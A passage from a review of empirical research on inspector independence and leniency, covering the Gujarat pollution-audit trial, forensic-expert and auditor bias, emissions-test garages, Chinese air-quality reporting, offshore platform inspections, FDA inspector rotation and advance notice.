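In January 2015, the board adopted most of the package. According to the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which helped to fund the trial, the board based the reform on the trial's findings. *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*, from the International Growth Centre (IGC), another funder, lists random assignment, an end to bargaining over fees, and random checks by independent technical staff, but not the accuracy bonus.

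### Whether honest reports reduced pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at 408 of the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. For scale, in one group of plants the standard deviation of biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, was 203 milligrams per litre, and the legal limit was 30.

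The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants had cut their pollution but mostly remained above the limit. The board's own penalties probably explain this, because a plant slightly above the limit had little to fear from an honest audit and so had little reason to clean up. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases when its inspectors found a plant less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in over 70% when they found one more than ten times over.

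The estimated fall depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the ordinary rules. When the researchers capped the highest readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They argue against capping because those plants had records of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

About 30% of plants filed no audit in a typical year of the trial, so any violations there went unreported by auditors, and the new rules did not clearly change this share. Some of these plants may have been ineligible or closed, but the worst polluters also had a reason to risk the penalty for not filing. When the researchers looked only at plants that had filed, the fall in pollution was smaller and statistically insignificant. They take this as a sign that especially dirty plants under the ordinary rules were not filing.

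Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and that the benefit from lower pollution was $7,300. They stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions and leave out part of what plants spent on cleaning up. They also warn that the results might fade after two years, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

### Who chooses which plants to inspect

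At the same time, the researchers ran an experiment with the board's own inspectors, whom plants do not appoint or pay. It changed how many inspections took place and who decided where the inspectors went, but not whom they worked for. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, describes the design in its summary *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. A lottery selected 481 of 960 plants in three districts for extra inspections. Each could expect one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. Officials had no say in which of these plants received the extra visits.

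Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, report that the plants' compliance rose only slightly even though the inspection rate had doubled. They attribute the weak effect to poor targeting. The board also penalized extreme violations most heavily, so many randomly chosen visits could have found a violation without leading to a costly penalty.

The researchers built an economic model to compare the random visits with the ones that officials choose, and used the experiment to estimate the model's main quantities. Officials concentrate their visits on the plants they expect to be dirtiest, which may receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants receive less than one. In the model's simulations, inspections that officials assign reduce pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. No group of plants in the experiment received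 extra targeted visits, so the factor of three depends on the model's assumptions.

The result is still a good reason not to replace all of an inspector's judgement with random selection. Assigning auditors at random prevents a plant from choosing a lenient one, but selecting plants at random prevents the inspectorate from using what it may know about where the worst violations are. That knowledge seems valuable in Gujarat even though it is incomplete. Duflo and colleagues found that the board had poor information about pollution at individual plants, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

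Levine, Toffel and Johnson's California study also selected workplaces at random. All its inspectors worked for the state's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, so the fall in injuries reflects the effect of being inspected rather than the effect of the inspectors' independence. Testing independence would require another group of workplaces whose inspectors answered to plant managers. The Gujarat audit trial could compare the two arrangements because plants in both groups had auditors.

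### Bias without a bargain

An inspector may also favour whoever hired her without making a deal or even noticing that she is doing it. In American courts, the prosecution and the defence can each hire a psychologist to assess how dangerous an offender is, and the two experts often work from the same file. If they disagree, each may have leaned towards the side that hired them, or the lawyers may have looked for experts who already agreed with them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains that researchers cannot separate these possibilities by studying real cases.

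In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offender files, and deceived each one into believing that either the prosecution or the defence had hired them. The files came from real past cases, and according to Big Think, every expert scored the same four. The experts used two well-established risk assessment scales. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence.

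Believing that they worked for one side was enough to shift these experts' scores, even though no lawyer had chosen them for their views and nobody had offered them more money for a helpful score. Every expert in this comparison had a side, however, so it does not show which group's scores were more accurate, or how a neutrally appointed expert would have scored the files. The experts also seem to have been unaware of the effect. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that they still did not see themselves as biased after the researchers sent them their scores to compare with the others'.

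Accountants show a similar, smaller effect. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment with 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer, and decided whether the company's proposed accounts were acceptable. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved the accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor (p = 0.037).

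An eight-point difference is modest, but the auditors only had to imagine the client, with no fee at stake and nobody to face afterwards. They also had unusual reasons to be careful. The consent form carried the title "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice. Since the cases had no clear answers, the experiment does not show whether the first group was too lenient or the second too strict.

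Moore and colleagues then tested whether people can set such a bias aside when they are paid to be accurate. They recruited 112 members of the public and put them in groups of four: a company's buyer, its seller, and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value. They earned a bonus if the estimate came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure, which was $14 million. The sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents believed that their role had lowered their estimates by only about $0.13 million, although their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

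Some agents earned a flat fee, some earned more if their client got a good price, and others hoped that the client would give them further business. These differences had no statistically significant effect on the private estimates. Even agents on a flat fee gave estimates that favoured their clients. But there were only about nine agents for each combination of role and payment, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of payment.

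In another experiment with 112 people, every agent received a flat fee, and the researchers varied how well the agents knew their clients. Some agents never met their clients, some sat beside them and only exchanged paperwork, and others spent a few minutes getting to know them. The sellers' agents again gave higher private estimates than the buyers' agents ($16.5 million versus $11.3 million). Agents who never met their clients seemed less biased, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

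Moore and colleagues conclude that heavier legal penalties do little to reduce a bias that people do not know they have. The Gujarat auditors became far more accurate when their terms changed, but they were reporting instrument readings, and someone who writes down a number without taking a measurement presumably knows it. Safety inspectors take readings too, but they also judge things such as whether a worn cable is still safe. Paying an inspector from a central pool may not be enough to remove bias from those judgements if she still thinks of the plant as her client.

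## Statistical studies of inspectors paid or chosen by the inspected

The auditors in the Gujarat trial worked under rules that the researchers had helped to design. Other studies use records of routine inspections to compare inspectors with stronger and weaker financial ties to the people they inspect. The largest of these studies covers 28 million inspections, which the inspectors carried out under their usual rules and incentives. Customers were not randomly assigned to inspectors, so the customers of lenient inspectors may differ from those of strict ones.

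### Garages that test their customers' cars

Many American states require cars to pass an emissions test, and most leave the testing to licensed private garages. The owner chooses the garage and pays for the test. He also chooses where to have the car serviced, and that work is worth much more to a garage. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, report that New York State fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. They cite an estimate of over $2,200 a year for servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, with a typical gross margin of 50%. The owner's future business serves as the favour described in the collusion models, so he does not need to offer a bribe or even mention a deal.

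A garage can also gain by wrongly failing a car, because it can then sell the owner repairs. In *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, Hubbard (1998) used records of individual transactions in California and found that customers were generally able to give garages and inspectors a reason to help them pass. His working paper, *Consumer Beliefs and Buyer and Seller Behavior in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, estimates that customers were 30% more likely to return to a garage where their car had passed than to one where it had failed. An independent garage that failed one more car per month lost an average of 5.6 inspections per month over the long run. Service stations and new-car dealers lost fewer.

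Customers may stay away after a failed test because the repair bill annoyed them or because they scrapped the car, rather than because the garage was strict. Either way, the garage loses business by failing the car, so it still has an incentive to be lenient.

Hubbard's figures on returning customers measure garages' incentive to pass cars that should fail, not how many garages acted on it. Bennett and colleagues cite three studies, including one by Hubbard, which estimated that garages in California, Mexico and New York fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. Those studies covered an older test that measures exhaust at the tailpipe. A mechanic can cheat on this test by substituting a cleaner car for the customer's, and a covert check in Salt Lake City in 2001 caught nearly 10% of garages doing so openly.

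The mechanics who run the tests seldom profit personally. Garages pay them almost entirely by the hour, and undercover operations have found few bribes. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier work in which two of them, Pierce and Snyder, found that inspectors who changed jobs conformed to the pass rate of their new garage. Leniency therefore seems to be mainly the garage's policy, and an honest mechanic who joins a lenient garage may not stay strict for long.

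### Garages with more rivals

Bennett and colleagues tested whether garages become more lenient when customers can easily go elsewhere. They analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 New York garages from 2007 to 2010, and counted the other garages within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) of each one. They adjusted for the car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the year of the test and the area.

Each additional neighbouring garage was associated with a 0.089 percentage point rise in the pass rate. Since 7% of cars failed, this is about one fewer failure in every 80. Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no garage had had a neighbour, about 2% of the failures on record. The effect is small, but it includes only the extra leniency from nearby competition. A garage with no neighbours still depends on its customers, so the study does not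 measure how much stricter garages would be if somebody else chose and paid them.

Garages with rivals could have a higher pass rate for innocent reasons. A garage without rivals might, for example, be too busy to fix small faults before a test. To look for signs of cheating, Bennett and colleagues used a difference in New York's rules for older and newer cars. The tests in their data read fault codes from the car's computer. A mechanic can erase these codes, but doing so also resets several "readiness indicators", which return only after substantial driving. New York allowed cars from 2000 or earlier to take the test with two indicators unset, but newer cars with only one, so erasing codes was an easier way to cheat with the older cars.

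The table gives the estimated effect of one more neighbour on different groups. Some rows add together two of Bennett and colleagues' estimates.

| Group | Change in pass rate per extra neighbour (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All tests | +0.089 |
| Cars from 2000 or earlier | +0.254 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | about 0 |
| Established garages | +0.073 |
| Garages in their first year of testing | +0.293 |
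| Ordinary cars | +0.107 |
| Luxury cars | no clear effect |
| Garages that test only their own fleet | −0.820 |

The whole effect of competition comes from older cars, which were easier to pass fraudulently. Older cars also fail more often, which might make the effect larger among them but would not easily explain why newer cars show none. New garages, which have few regular customers, responded about four times as strongly to competition as established ones. Owners of luxury cars were less likely than other owners to switch garages when there were others nearby, and their cars did not clearly benefit from competition. Bennett and colleagues doubt that it matters much whether mechanics in neighbouring garages teach each other how to cheat, because the tricks are easy and mechanics often change jobs.

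The last row covers garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department, a university or an electricity company. Bennett and colleagues use these garages as a check because they have no customers to lose, and report that they did not become more lenient when there were more garages nearby. But the estimates imply that they became noticeably stricter, whereas a clean check would have shown no change. Areas with more garages must therefore differ in some way that the study did not adjust for. City driving may be harder on vehicles, for instance. If that also applies to ordinary cars, competition has a larger effect than the study estimates, but the missing factor could be something else. Bennett and colleagues say they cannot definitively interpret their results as causal, since the number of competitors in an area is not random.

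In the same estimates, among garages with no neighbours, those testing their own fleets passed 4.3 percentage points fewer vehicles than those open to the public, after the same adjustments. This is surprising because the fleet testers worked for the vehicles' owner and so had less structural independence than a commercial garage. One possible reason is that a fleet owner such as a university gains little from a false pass on a van it has to maintain anyway. The fleet vehicles may also have been in worse condition.

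Commercial garages also differ from one another. Pierce and Toffel (2013), in *The Role of Organizational Scope and Governance in Strengthening Private Monitoring*, analysed millions of emissions tests in a state that had outsourced them. They found that the services a garage sells and the way its owners govern it can reduce the conflict of interest. They argue that these features affect the garage's concern for its reputation, its customers' loyalty, the harm a government penalty would do it, and how closely the firm monitors its own work. For example, a company that would lose other business along with its testing licence has more reason to test honestly. But different kinds of garage may attract different cars. A dealer will have a higher pass rate without being lenient if its customers look after their cars better.

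The pattern also appears outside garages. Harvard Business School's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* summarises a review by Short and Toffel of research on auditors who check company accounts, compliance with government regulations and working conditions at suppliers. Short and Toffel found that auditors tend to be more lenient when they face more competition and when they can sell other services to the firm they audit.

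### Officials who reported their own air quality

In China, local governments were the inspectors with a conflict of interest. City environmental bureaus collected readings from air-quality monitoring stations and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them. The central government also set air-quality targets for local officials and linked their promotion to how well they met them. A bureau could leave out the most polluted hours and days or report a lower number.

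In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2013) had already found signs of this in daily data from 2001 to 2010 on PM10, airborne particles no more than 10 micrometres across. In about half of the cities, the reported levels showed a suspicious break at the cut-off for what officials counted as a "blue-sky day". Like the cluster of readings just below the limit in Gujarat, this break is evidence of cheating near a threshold, but it can't be used to measure how much officials cheated on days when pollution was far from the cut-off.

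A reform that began in 2012 allowed researchers to find out. The central government connected the stations to a network that sent their readings to Beijing and the public in real time. Software raised an alert when a station's readings differed from those of nearby stations. The stations received new instruments for some other pollutants but still measured PM10 with the same equipment and method, so better measurement could not explain a change in the PM10 readings.

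Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied 654 stations in 123 cities, using the exact day on which each city switched. They used a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden jump at a known date. The researchers fit one trend to the readings before the switch and another to the readings after it, and measure the gap between the two lines on the day itself:

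reported PM10 = jump at the switch + trend on that side of the switch + effects of station, month and weather

Pollution may rise or fall gradually for many reasons, and the trends account for such changes. The air should not become much dirtier on the day a computer begins to transmit the readings, so a jump in the readings that day probably comes from the reporting.

Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre after the switch and stayed higher. The increase was 35% of the post-switch average of 99.5. If that average is close to the true level, cities had been reporting only about two-thirds of their pollution.

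Bad weather is unlikely to explain the jump, because the rise in readings was permanent and satellite measurements of particles in the air showed no jump at the switch. Weather was a concern because many cities switched on one of two shared deadlines, in the first days of January 2013 and January 2014. Half of the cities in the first group switched before their deadline, as they were allowed to. Greenstone and colleagues were concerned that officials might have chosen a time of year when pollution was falling, to hide their earlier underreporting. That would have made the jump smaller, so the true gap could be larger than 35%.

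Officials may have produced part of the gap without breaking the rules. Before the reform, a bureau needed only 12 hours of readings to calculate a daily average, and afterwards it needed 20. Under the old rule, an official could have underreported pollution by leaving out the worst hours, without making up any readings.

The study comes unusually close to isolating one term of the detection identity, because the instruments were already measuring the pollution and the reform mainly changed how much of it the bureaus reported. In the Gujarat trial, by contrast, the auditors may have started taking measurements they had previously skipped.

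Underreporting varied greatly among cities. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), the estimated jump was positive in over 70% of the 74 cities analysed separately, and statistically significant at the 5% level in 33 of them. Poorer cities and those with dirtier air tended to underreport more. This pattern is consistent with officials concealing more pollution when they have more at stake.

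The reform removed the officials' control over the readings but did not make them independent, since they kept their jobs, superiors and targets. This approach works only where an instrument can do the inspecting. The reform combined real-time transmission, automatic alerts, publication and stricter data requirements, and the study cannot separate their effects.

### Operators who choose lenient inspectors

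Shipping is a more hazardous industry in which the inspected party chooses the inspector. A shipowner hires a classification society, a private organisation that checks whether the ship meets the society's technical standards and issues a certificate. Insurers and potential buyers may rely on this certificate. There are about 50 such societies, and an owner who dislikes one can switch to another. When the ship enters a foreign port, that country's inspectors, whom the owner does not choose, may also examine it.

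*Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?* (Cariou and Wolff, 2011) used six years of these port inspections, covering 7,500 vessels. Ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change either their classification society or their country of registration. Ships that had changed before were more likely to do so again.

Cariou and Wolff's study is good evidence that the worst ships change certifiers most often, but not that their new certifiers are more lenient. Owners of bad ships may be looking for leniency, but there are other possible explanations. Port authorities consider a ship's certifier and country of registration when they decide which ships to inspect, so Cariou and Wolff tested whether owners switch to avoid inspections. An owner with that aim might prefer a certifier with a good reputation, which could well be a strict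 one. A strict certifier might also drop a ship that it no longer wants to certify.

This kind of sorting can distort any comparison of inspectors whom operators choose. In an invented example, a strict inspector's clients have 10 violations each and she reports 80% of them, while a lenient inspector's clients have 20 each and he reports 40%. Both report 8 violations per client, so their records look the same even though she missed 2 per client and he missed 12.

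Although sorting hides leniency in the inspection records, it exaggerates leniency in the accident figures. A researcher who compared later accidents might blame the lenient inspector for all 10 of the extra missed violations. But the strict inspector would have missed 4 at each plant run by the lenient inspector's clients, so 2 of the 10 are due to the worse operators and only 8 to leniency.

Sorting may therefore have made Bennett and colleagues' estimate too low. If owners of dirty cars seek out lenient garages, those garages test more cars that ought to fail, which lowers their pass rates and makes them look stricter than they are. Adjusting for make, model and mileage removes only some of this bias, because two cars of the same model and mileage can be in very different condition.

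The Chinese study avoids the problem by comparing each station before and after the switch. A similar study of ships would follow the same vessel through a change of classification society and use port inspections to test whether the new society had missed more faults than the old one. It would still have to allow for the possibility that the owner switched because the ship's condition was about to get worse.

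## Statistical studies of familiarity, expertise and advance notice

An oil company in the Gulf of Mexico cannot hire, pay or dismiss the federal inspectors who check its platforms. These inspectors therefore have the independence that commercial garages and privately hired auditors lack, but they may still miss violations if they have too little time, lack training, go easy on a crew they know, or arrive on a day the crew has prepared for.

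### Adding an inspector to the team

In 2011, about 55 inspectors covered more than 3,000 production platforms in the Gulf, each of which must be inspected at least once a year. Inspectors fly out by helicopter, walk around the platform, review its paperwork and watch the operator test the safety devices. When they find a violation, they can issue a warning, shut down a piece of equipment (a "component shut-in") or stop all production (a "facility shut-in"). About 2.4% of inspections lead to a facility shut-in, which can cost a large platform over $900,000 a day.

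The regulator may send larger teams to platforms where it expects trouble, so a simple comparison of large and small teams could be misleading. *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence* (Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen, 2013) avoids this problem by using changes in team size caused by the weather. The inspection office chooses the day's platforms before it knows where helicopters can fly. If high winds prevent flights to part of the district, the inspectors due to go there join colleagues flying elsewhere. Some platforms therefore get an extra inspector for reasons unrelated to their own condition.

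The researchers analysed 2,008 inspections flown from Lake Jackson, Texas, between October 2003 and September 2010. They measured how unevenly the wind was blowing across the district at 8 a.m., using the standard deviation of wind speed at five buoys. In essence, they then calculated

effect of an added inspector = change in sanctions on unevenly windy days ÷ change in team size on those days

When the standard deviation was one metre per second higher, teams had 0.062 more inspectors on average, or one extra for every 16 inspections. The estimates imply that these teams also ordered about 0.0156 more facility shut-ins per inspection. Dividing 0.0156 by 0.062 gives 0.252 shut-ins for each added inspector, about seven times the average of 0.034 per inspection.

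Dividing by such a small change in team size makes the result imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.48. The simple comparison, which ignores the weather, gives only 0.034 per added inspector. Muehlenbachs and colleagues attribute part of the difference to team size. Very uneven winds produced many teams of three or more, and in the simple comparison the third inspector made much more difference than the second. But no added inspector in that comparison made a difference as large as 0.252. The evidence that adding an inspector leads to more severe sanctions is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the effect.

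This uncertainty matters when a regulator chooses between larger teams and more visits. A lone inspector orders an average of 0.021 facility shut-ins per visit. Muehlenbachs and colleagues point out that adding her to another team would produce twelve times as many, and conclude that a regulator who wants severe sanctions should send larger teams on fewer inspections. In the simple comparison, however, a second inspector adds only 0.013 shut-ins, fewer than she would order by inspecting another platform alone, while a third adds about 0.1.

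An extra inspector could help the team notice more violations or make it easier to report them. When two inspectors visit, one reads the paperwork while the other watches the safety tests, so each has more time. A colleague may also make it harder for the crew to talk an inspector out of a sanction. Government investigators heard that platform staff made remarks such as "there goes my bonus". The rules specify a sanction for each kind of violation but leave some room for interpretation. A leak calls for a warning if the crew has fixed it, but a shut-in if it is continuing.

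An earlier version of the paper, *The Effect of Inspector Group Size and Familiarity on Enforcement and Deterrence* (Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen, 2013), argues that larger teams both observe more violations and punish them more severely. The evidence for more severe punishment is weak. If larger teams only observed more violations, warnings should also rise, but the estimated effect on warnings is too imprecise to rule out either a large rise or a large fall. The data are also too limited to determine whether larger teams prevented accidents.

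Muehlenbachs and colleagues also cite evidence from sport, which is mixed. Adding a third referee in basketball made decisions more accurate and deterred fouls, but Levitt found no evidence that adding a referee in ice hockey changed the number of penalised infractions.

### Inspectors who return to the same site

In October 2003, the offshore regulator closed its office in Corpus Christi and began flying inspectors to that area from Lake Jackson. As a result, platforms in the merged area more often received inspectors who had not been there before. Muehlenbachs and colleagues compared these platforms with the rest of the Gulf, before and after the closure. They measured familiarity by the number of times the inspector had visited the same platform in the previous five years. An inspector new to a platform may still know the operator from its other platforms, so this does not measure familiarity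 with the operator.

The table gives unadjusted figures for January 2000 to September 2003 and October 2003 to December 2006. All rows except the first show figures per 100 inspections.

| | Merged area, before | Merged area, after | Rest of Gulf, before | Rest of Gulf, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector's earlier visits to the platform (average) | 1.39 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Warnings | 55 | 40 | 43 | 35 |
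| Component shut-ins | 38 | 46 | 42 | 29 |
| Facility shut-ins | 3.4 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Incidents in the next 12 months | 4.1 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 10.5 |

After adjusting for differences between platforms, operators and inspectors, Muehlenbachs and colleagues estimate that the closure added 23 component shut-ins per 100 inspections. They found no significant change in warnings or facility shut-ins. They interpret the result as evidence that inspectors are stricter with crews they know less well.

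The table shows that most of the estimated effect comes from a fall in component shut-ins outside the merged area, which makes the result less convincing. Shut-ins rose by 8 per 100 inspections in the merged area but fell by almost 13 elsewhere. The comparison works only if the merged area would have had a similar fall without the merger. Trends in the two areas were similar before the closure, which supports that assumption. But when the researchers estimated the effect separately for each year, it was statistically significant only in 2009 and 2010, more than five years after the closure. Merging two offices may also have changed other things, such as how strictly supervisors expected inspectors to apply the rules.

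The effect on accidents is also unclear. Muehlenbachs and colleagues estimate a statistically significant fall of 1.5 reported incidents per 100 inspections in the following six months, but no change in injuries and deaths. Elsewhere in the same paper, they write that they found no significant effect on incidents. Operators report these incidents themselves, and the regulator widened the reporting rules in July 2006. The main results in the paper's 2015 revision do not include familiarity.

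Medical devices allow a better test of what familiar inspectors miss, because a faulty device may later be recalled. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, studied plants inspected by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Their data covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants over seven years, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations*. They used a Cox proportional hazards model to estimate how the recall rate varied with a plant's characteristics and inspection history.

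Inspection results reliably predicted recalls when the investigator was new to the plant, but became less reliable predictors as the same investigator returned. The recall rate was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit than after the first, and 57% higher after the third, regardless of the recorded result.

According to estimates in the online appendix, at the model's baseline level of experience, plants where the FDA took no action had a recall rate about 27% lower than plants where it took official action, the most serious outcome. Each further visit by the same investigator removed about half of that original difference, so after two more visits a clean result predicted almost no reduction in the recall rate.

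The FDA might have sent the same investigators back to plants that already worried it. Ball and colleagues adjusted for recent recalls, the type of inspection and the number of products. They also found that neither a plant's recent recalls nor its previous inspection result predicted how often its investigator had been there before. But plants whose devices needed the FDA's most demanding form of approval did have investigators who had been there more often, and the plants may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. A recall can also result from a good inspection, if an investigator's questions lead the company to discover a defect, so the higher recall rate does not directly measure missed violations.

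Investigators who knew a plant were about as likely to impose official action as those who did not. But recalls were more common after visits by investigators who knew the plant, so one might have expected them to find serious problems more often. The similar rates of official action may therefore be weaker evidence against leniency than they first appear.

Restaurant inspections in Florida show more directly that inspectors record fewer violations when they return. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found that a new inspector reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had recorded on a second visit. They adjusted for differences in strictness between inspectors, so the new inspector's standards should not explain the gap. They attribute it to inspectors being more attentive on a first visit.

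Muehlenbachs and colleagues describe a 2011 version of Jin and Lee's research as evidence of collusion between inspectors and restaurants. Inattention and collusion would both lead inspectors to record fewer violations on repeat visits, but they call for different remedies. A stiffer penalty for concealment might deter an inspector who is protecting a friend, but it would have little effect on one who no longer looks behind the refrigerator because it was clean last time. An inspector may also sympathise with the industry without noticing that this affects her work. Muehlenbachs and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Makkai and Braithwaite, in which nursing-home inspectors who identified with the industry were more likely to give homes good ratings.

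The same pattern appears among private auditors who check whether suppliers follow their customers' codes of conduct. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide and found that audit teams recorded fewer violations when they had been to the supplier before. They also recorded fewer when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit, so familiarity seems to matter in addition to the financial conflict that the Gujarat trial studied. However, a supplier may have fixed some earlier violations before a team returned, which would reduce the count even if the auditors were equally careful.

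### Training and experience

In the supply-chain audits, less experienced and less trained teams also recorded fewer violations, which suggests that an inspectorate can't solve the problem of familiarity simply by sending beginners. All-male teams recorded fewer violations than teams that included women, perhaps because women notice different things or because workers tell them more. The teams were not assigned at random, so these differences may also reflect the kinds of factory to which audit firms sent them.

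Extra knowledge can help inspectors detect more violations. Florida gave its restaurant inspectors a handheld device that reminded them of about 1,000 possible violations. Lee and Jin, in *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance*, analysed inspections from July 2003 to June 2009 and found that inspectors detected 11% more violations after adopting the device. It did not change who employed the inspectors or who received their reports, so the increase cannot be due to greater independence.

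The gain from the device is almost as large as the 13% to 18% gain from sending a new inspector. Both figures come from restaurant hygiene inspections in one state, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But a list only covers violations that someone has already thought of, so it would be less useful at a site with an unusual process, where the inspector has to work out what could go wrong.

General experience had a weaker relationship with recalls in the medical-device study. In most of the models in the appendix, the number of earlier inspections an investigator had done at other plants made almost no difference. When Ball and colleagues adjusted for fixed differences between investigators, each earlier inspection elsewhere was associated with a recall rate about 1% lower, and investigators had done about 23 on average. In the same model, experience at the plant itself was associated with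 a higher recall rate.

### Rotation among experts

The best inspector in these studies is therefore someone who knows the work well but does not know the site too well. Inspectors usually acquire both kinds of knowledge together, since someone who checks the presses at one plant for ten years learns about presses and also gets used to the plant. If she spends those years visiting many plants, she can learn as much about presses without getting so used to any one plant. Rotating trained inspectors among sites is a way to get the benefit of expertise with less of the harm from familiarity.

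The Florida results allow a rough estimate of the combined benefit of a new inspector and the device. If a returning inspector without the device records 100 violations, a new inspector might record about 115, and the returning inspector might record 111 with the device. If the two effects multiply, a new inspector with the device would record about 128. Nobody has tested this combination, and the two effects may overlap, since a list of reminders could help most when attention has begun to fade.

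Inspectors may be able to return to a plant after being rotated away from it. Ball and colleagues divided 1,570 repeat visits into back-to-back visits, in which the investigator had also done the plant's previous inspection, and returns after a colleague's inspection. About 73% were back-to-back. In one of the appendix's models, each back-to-back visit raised the recall rate by about 22%, while each return after a colleague's inspection lowered it by about 40%. The second figure is less certain because there were only 423 such returns. Still, it suggests that knowledge of a plant is useful if another investigator has inspected it in between.

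Ball and colleagues propose both rotation and sequencing, which means paying attention to the order in which investigators visit. The difference affects staffing. If a plant is inspected five times and no investigator may return, the inspectorate needs five people qualified to inspect it. If two investigators alternate, it needs only two, and each returns with some knowledge of the plant. Alternation may be the only practical form of rotation in a specialised industry with few experts.

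Muehlenbachs and colleagues report that the Gulf inspectorate followed a similar rule. Inspectors could usually choose their own platforms, but the lead inspector made sure that nobody went to the same one in consecutive years. If the rule already applied before 2003, the fall in familiarity after the office closure came mostly from a drop in returns that were not back-to-back. The rise in component shut-ins would then fit poorly with the medical-device result, in which such returns were associated with fewer recalls, though neither finding is strong enough to settle the matter.

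Rotation also costs money, because inspectors have to travel further to unfamiliar sites. Muehlenbachs and colleagues estimate that helicopter travel in the Gulf cost about $30,000 per inspector in 2003, when starting salaries for offshore inspectors were about $32,000 to $51,000. Few inspectorates need helicopters, but travel by car also leaves inspectors less time to look for violations.

Rotating inspectors also loses knowledge of the site, as economic models of independence predict. A returning inspector may remember which valve stuck last year, or notice that a crew has moved a detector. In the Gulf, in Florida and at the medical-device plants, this advantage seems to have been smaller than the harm from familiarity. All three groups worked from detailed written rules, which probably made the job easier for newcomers. Where every installation is different, a newcomer might spend most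 of her first visit learning how the site works. An inspectorate can reduce this loss by keeping good records, pairing newcomers with someone who knows the site, or letting inspectors return after a break. Some standing inspectorates limit the length of tours, which is a blunter way to prevent inspectors from becoming too familiar with a site.

### Advance notice

Managers who know when an inspector is coming can correct or hide violations beforehand, so some laws forbid advance notice. The studies of oil platforms cannot measure how much difference advance notice makes, because the regulator announces most offshore inspections so that the helicopter has somewhere to land. Only about three of the 2,008 inspections in the team-size study were unannounced.

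Advance notice could still have affected the study of familiarity. Unannounced visits made up 6.4% of inspections in the merged area before the Corpus Christi office closed, but only 0.35% afterwards. Muehlenbachs and colleagues adjusted for this. If surprise visits find more violations, making fewer of them would have reduced the number of component shut-ins, so this change is unlikely to explain why shut-ins rose.

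The Gujarat trial gives a rough upper limit for the effect of advance notice on pollution readings. Auditors under the new rules made appointments, while the back-checks were unannounced. If those auditors did not overstate pollution, notice can explain at most the 5.4-point gap between their readings and the back-checks. This gap is about one violation in seven, and false reports probably account for part of it. The limit applies only to plants whose auditors expected back-checks, and to pollution that a plant could reduce for a day by running its equipment properly.

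The effect of notice should depend largely on how long a violation takes to fix. A foreman can put the guard back on a press in a few minutes, and a hospital can clear a blocked fire exit in an afternoon. Many faults that FDA investigators find in device plants take much longer. The appendix to Ball and colleagues' study reproduces findings that companies had not properly validated a test method, had no adequate procedure for controlling suppliers, or had not updated a risk assessment. A company with a week's notice could hardly validate a manufacturing process, although it might tidy up or falsify the records.

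The mix of violations can greatly change the measured effect of advance notice. Suppose two plants each have 100 violations, and an inspector sees 40% of those present when she arrives. At the first plant, staff can fix 70 violations within the notice period, so an announced inspector sees 12 instead of 40. At the second, they can fix only 5, so she sees 38. A comparison of announced and unannounced visits would show a large effect at the first plant and almost none at the second, even though the inspectors were equally good.

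Results may also differ between inspection programmes because the mix of violations differs. A survey that mainly checks whether a hospital has written policies and trained its staff may find much the same problems with or without notice. A visit to a drug factory may depend more on surprise if the inspector wants to see how workers behave on an ordinary day, or find records before anyone can destroy them. The length of notice matters too, since a hospital that knows its survey date months ahead can fix things that a factory with two days' notice cannot.

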